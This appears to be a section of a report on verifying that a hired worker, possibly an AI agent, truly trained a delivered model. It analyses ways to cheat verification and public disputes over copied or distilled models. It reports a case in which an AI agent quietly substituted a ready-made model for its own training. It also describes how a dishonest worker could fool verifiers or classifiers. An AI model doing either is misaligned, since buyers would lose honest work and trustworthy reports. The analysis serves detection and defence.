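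A dishonest worker can exploit these marked stages by claiming that a faked stage used an alternative seed. A verifier who finds that the normal seed doesn't fit will test only one of the two alternatives. If that doesn't fit either, the verifier assumes the worker used the other one. With five honest verifiers deciding by majority, an audited fake gets through half the time. In the example above, the chance of catching the worker falls from 67% to 41%, and the necessary loss rises from 0.3 to about 0.5 times the training cost. If two of the five verifiers work with the cheat, the necessary loss rises to about 1.7 times the training cost. A buyer who does the checking personally avoids this problem because they don't need marked stages.

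For workers who care more about planting a hidden behaviour than about money, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding tests for unusual training data or updates.

### What if the approved data came from a teacher?

All these methods check that a particular program turned particular inputs into the delivered weights. Like replay, they can't show who wrote the inputs, so a worker who supplies the data can still use a teacher model to write it beforehand.

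Running the program on a protected machine without internet access would stop it from querying a teacher during training, but not from using text the teacher generated earlier. The buyer could also require the worker to collect the data with an attested program that signs a list of the web pages it downloads. The list would show where the worker found the text, though some of those pages might contain model output.

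Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a worker could prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, flags at most a certain share of the committed data. The verifier would choose documents at random, and the worker would prove how the classifier labelled them. A buyer could use this with a classifier for model-written text. A sample of about 15,000 documents would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the flagged share of the whole dataset is at most one percentage point higher than in the sample.

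The result would be only as reliable as the classifier. If it misses half of all model-written text, a dataset in which it flags 5% could be 10% or more model-written. Because the classifier is public, a worker could also run it before committing to the data and keep only the teacher's texts that it doesn't flag.

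## What has happened when workers were suspected?

The public case closest to a buyer checking a hired worker is South Korea's national foundation-model project, in which the state supplies the teams with computing power. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the science ministry planned to expand its supply to around 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, on a budget of 40 billion won for each of the three remaining teams. Just before the project's first evaluation in January 2026, critics accused two teams of using weights from Chinese models. One accusation proved false within three days, but the other was true, and that team lost its place in the project.

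### Upstage opens its training records

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' normalisation layers. Anyone could check that figure, because both companies had published their weights.

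Upstage responded the next day with evidence that only it had. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 more watched online, Digital Today reported. He also argued that normalisation layers look alike in most language models. On 3 January, Ko apologised to anyone taken aback by his sudden accusation and said he had published it before checking further because the project mattered to the whole country.

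The apology was for the manner of the accusation, but Sionic AI later revised the technical conclusion too. It compared every normalisation layer in Solar with every one in GLM. After correcting for the layers' shared average, it found that layers in the same position were hardly more alike than layers in different positions. If Solar had been derived from GLM, layers in the same position should have matched best.

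Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that the disputed layers made up only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different. But Ko hadn't examined the rest, so the figure doesn't establish that it was different. Kim also said that Solar shared just 41% of its 196,000 vocabulary entries with GLM, while related models usually share more than 70%. But the 80,000 shared entries are about 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary, so the percentage depends on which model's vocabulary it is measured against. A model with a new vocabulary can also still contain copied layers.

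The checkpoints were potentially much better evidence. If Upstage had started from GLM, its earliest checkpoints should resemble GLM most. Checkpoints going back to random weights would refute the accusation if replaying training steps linked them to the released model, but neither newspaper mentions anyone doing this.

The ministry's outside experts then reviewed all five teams. In a briefing published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that every team except Naver Cloud had designed its own model and trained its own weights. Some experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited other people's work, but considered this an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail the teams. In the second evaluation, in August, Upstage came second of four teams with 69.9 points, less than a point behind the leader.

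Upstage could respond within a day because it had kept its records. An honest worker who had deleted the checkpoints to save space would have had only the statistical argument.

### Naver Cloud and the borrowed encoder

The second accusation was about Naver Cloud's image encoder. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) describes an analysis that found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between it and an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. Such a figure can be misleading, as Ko's was, but Naver admitted using the Qwen encoder.

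The ministry didn't need a statistical test either, because Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used an open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. The vice-minister said that developers commonly use external encoders, but he objected to Naver freezing the weights instead of training them. In remarks quoted by The Korea Times, he said that even a team that started from an open model should have completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with data it had obtained itself.

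Naver later told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one played only a small part. The ministry said this explanation came too late to count. Naver would have advanced on scores alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Naver accepted the decision and chose not to reapply.

Naver had disclosed what it did, so the dispute was over what the buyer had ordered. The ministry said Naver had never asked whether the encoder was acceptable. Critics replied that the ministry hadn't defined "from scratch" clearly enough, and some also questioned the requirement itself. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argues that the state should care whether a team has the legal rights and practical control to modify and run its model.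 A team can have both without training every part from random weights.

The ministry kept its requirement but promised to score teams according to how much of the training they did themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* reports that an official also said new applicants would have to document their own development, for instance with loss logs. Such logs are much better evidence when submitted with checkpoints. In the second evaluation, outside experts also checked whether each team met a minimum standard of independence (Seo, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

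An industry representative told the Asia Business Daily that all five original teams appeared to have started from Chinese architectures. If so, similar structure or code was poor evidence of copied weights in this contest, since a team could borrow a design and still train it from random weights.

### Huawei's unresolved dispute

A dispute in China the previous summer ended less satisfactorily. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, and an anonymous group called HonestAGI soon accused the company of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the group argues that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it converted Qwen from an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

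The group compared how the spread of the attention weights changed from layer to layer. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's and Qwen's feed-forward layers, examined separately, also looked alike.

This is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof. Correlations between different Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a high value might partly reflect a similar design or training recipe. HonestAGI also noticed that Pangu and Qwen divide text into different tokens, and guessed that Huawei had replaced the mismatched embeddings with random ones. That is possible, but the group offered no evidence for it.

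Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. Its research lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and hadn't continued training anyone else's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had licensed and labelled properly. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* mentions no logs or checkpoints in its account of the statement. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that a former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

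Someone removed HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, although an archived copy remained. A year later, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) stated that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers during the dispute. It also says people argued for days over the 0.927 figure before anyone compared it with the values for unrelated models.

The public had only a correlation and a denial to judge by. If Huawei had been working for a buyer entitled to the early checkpoints, the buyer could have compared them with Qwen. That comparison would have been more informative because further training would have had little time to obscure any copying.

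### Who notices a copied model?

Bin Adil and Aamir also recount two cases from 2024 in which outsiders exposed false claims. In June, the makers of Llama3-V turned out to have copied much of it from the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Huang, in *Is Plagiarism a Stain on Open-Source AI?*, describes allegations that month against three developers based in the United States, two of them Stanford undergraduates. In September, a developer promoted Reflection-70B as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, but volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims were false.

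Each investigation happened only because someone with the right skills took an interest. A hired worker's model may never get this scrutiny, because the buyer may not publish it. Even public models often lack a stated origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no parent model listed.

Their tool makes a first check much easier. In about two minutes, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model, which totals about 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with 37 known base models. In a test on real models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Because the test included so few comparisons, a match should lead to a closer look before anyone makes an accusation. Like other methods that compare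 weights, the tool can't detect distillation.

A buyer who hires an AI agent can often see much more of the work. The agent that submitted a ready-made model to Rank and colleagues admitted it in its script. A more secretive agent might not admit it, but it would still have to load the other model's weights from somewhere. If the buyer controls the machine, a record of downloads and opened files could reveal the substitution. This one admitted case proves that agents sometimes substitute a ready-made model, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

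### What do a teacher's access logs prove?

In the largest disputes about distillation in 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese laboratories, not hired workers, of training on the answers of American models. The public evidence came largely from the teacher models' providers, who can see who sends questions and how many.

Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It accused Alibaba's Qwen operation of obtaining 28.8 million more through nearly 25,000 accounts. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, reports these figures and says the accusation against Alibaba led to American threats of sanctions.

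The totals are large, but they average only about 670 exchanges per account in the first group and 1,150 in the second, which a busy customer might reach for ordinary reasons. The accusation therefore depends on how well Anthropic could show that the accounts belonged together and that a particular company controlled them. Even if it got both right, it couldn't tell from a log of questions what the customer did with the answers. A laboratory could also have used some of them to test its own model or compare it with a rival's.

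Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But it has information that nobody can get from a finished model, such as the exact questions and when each account asked them. If those questions formed a systematic series of exercises, distillation would be a more likely explanation than ordinary use.

In July, the American government made a more specific accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had conducted "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make its new model, Kimi K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist of intellectual property.

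Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that AI researchers complained that the officials had given no evidence. They also argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. The first objection bears on whether Moonshot distilled the models at all. The second would matter less to a buyer, who can forbid distillation in a contract even where the law allows it.

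Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained the whole model on Fable's public answers. They are weaker evidence against a short round of fine-tuning on those answers at the end, which can work with a few thousand examples, and they are no evidence against distillation from older American models. But the accusers still had to supply evidence of distillation, and a gap in Moonshot's defence is not such evidence.

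In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies. According to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026), the agencies called it "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", but accepted that distillation is also a legitimate research technique.

Stan also reports that in 2023 ByteDance's founder barred its researchers from distilling rival models. Anthropic hasn't accused ByteDance of distillation, but it has accused several smaller laboratories whose models have since overtaken ByteDance's. This fits the idea that distillation gave the smaller laboratories an advantage, but the companies differ in many other ways.

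A buyer has no access to such logs when it suspects a hired worker. The contract could require the worker to list its accounts with model providers and to let those providers confirm how much it used each account. This would catch careless workers, but a dishonest one could use accounts under other names. If the worker runs an open model on its own machines, no provider has a log of that use.
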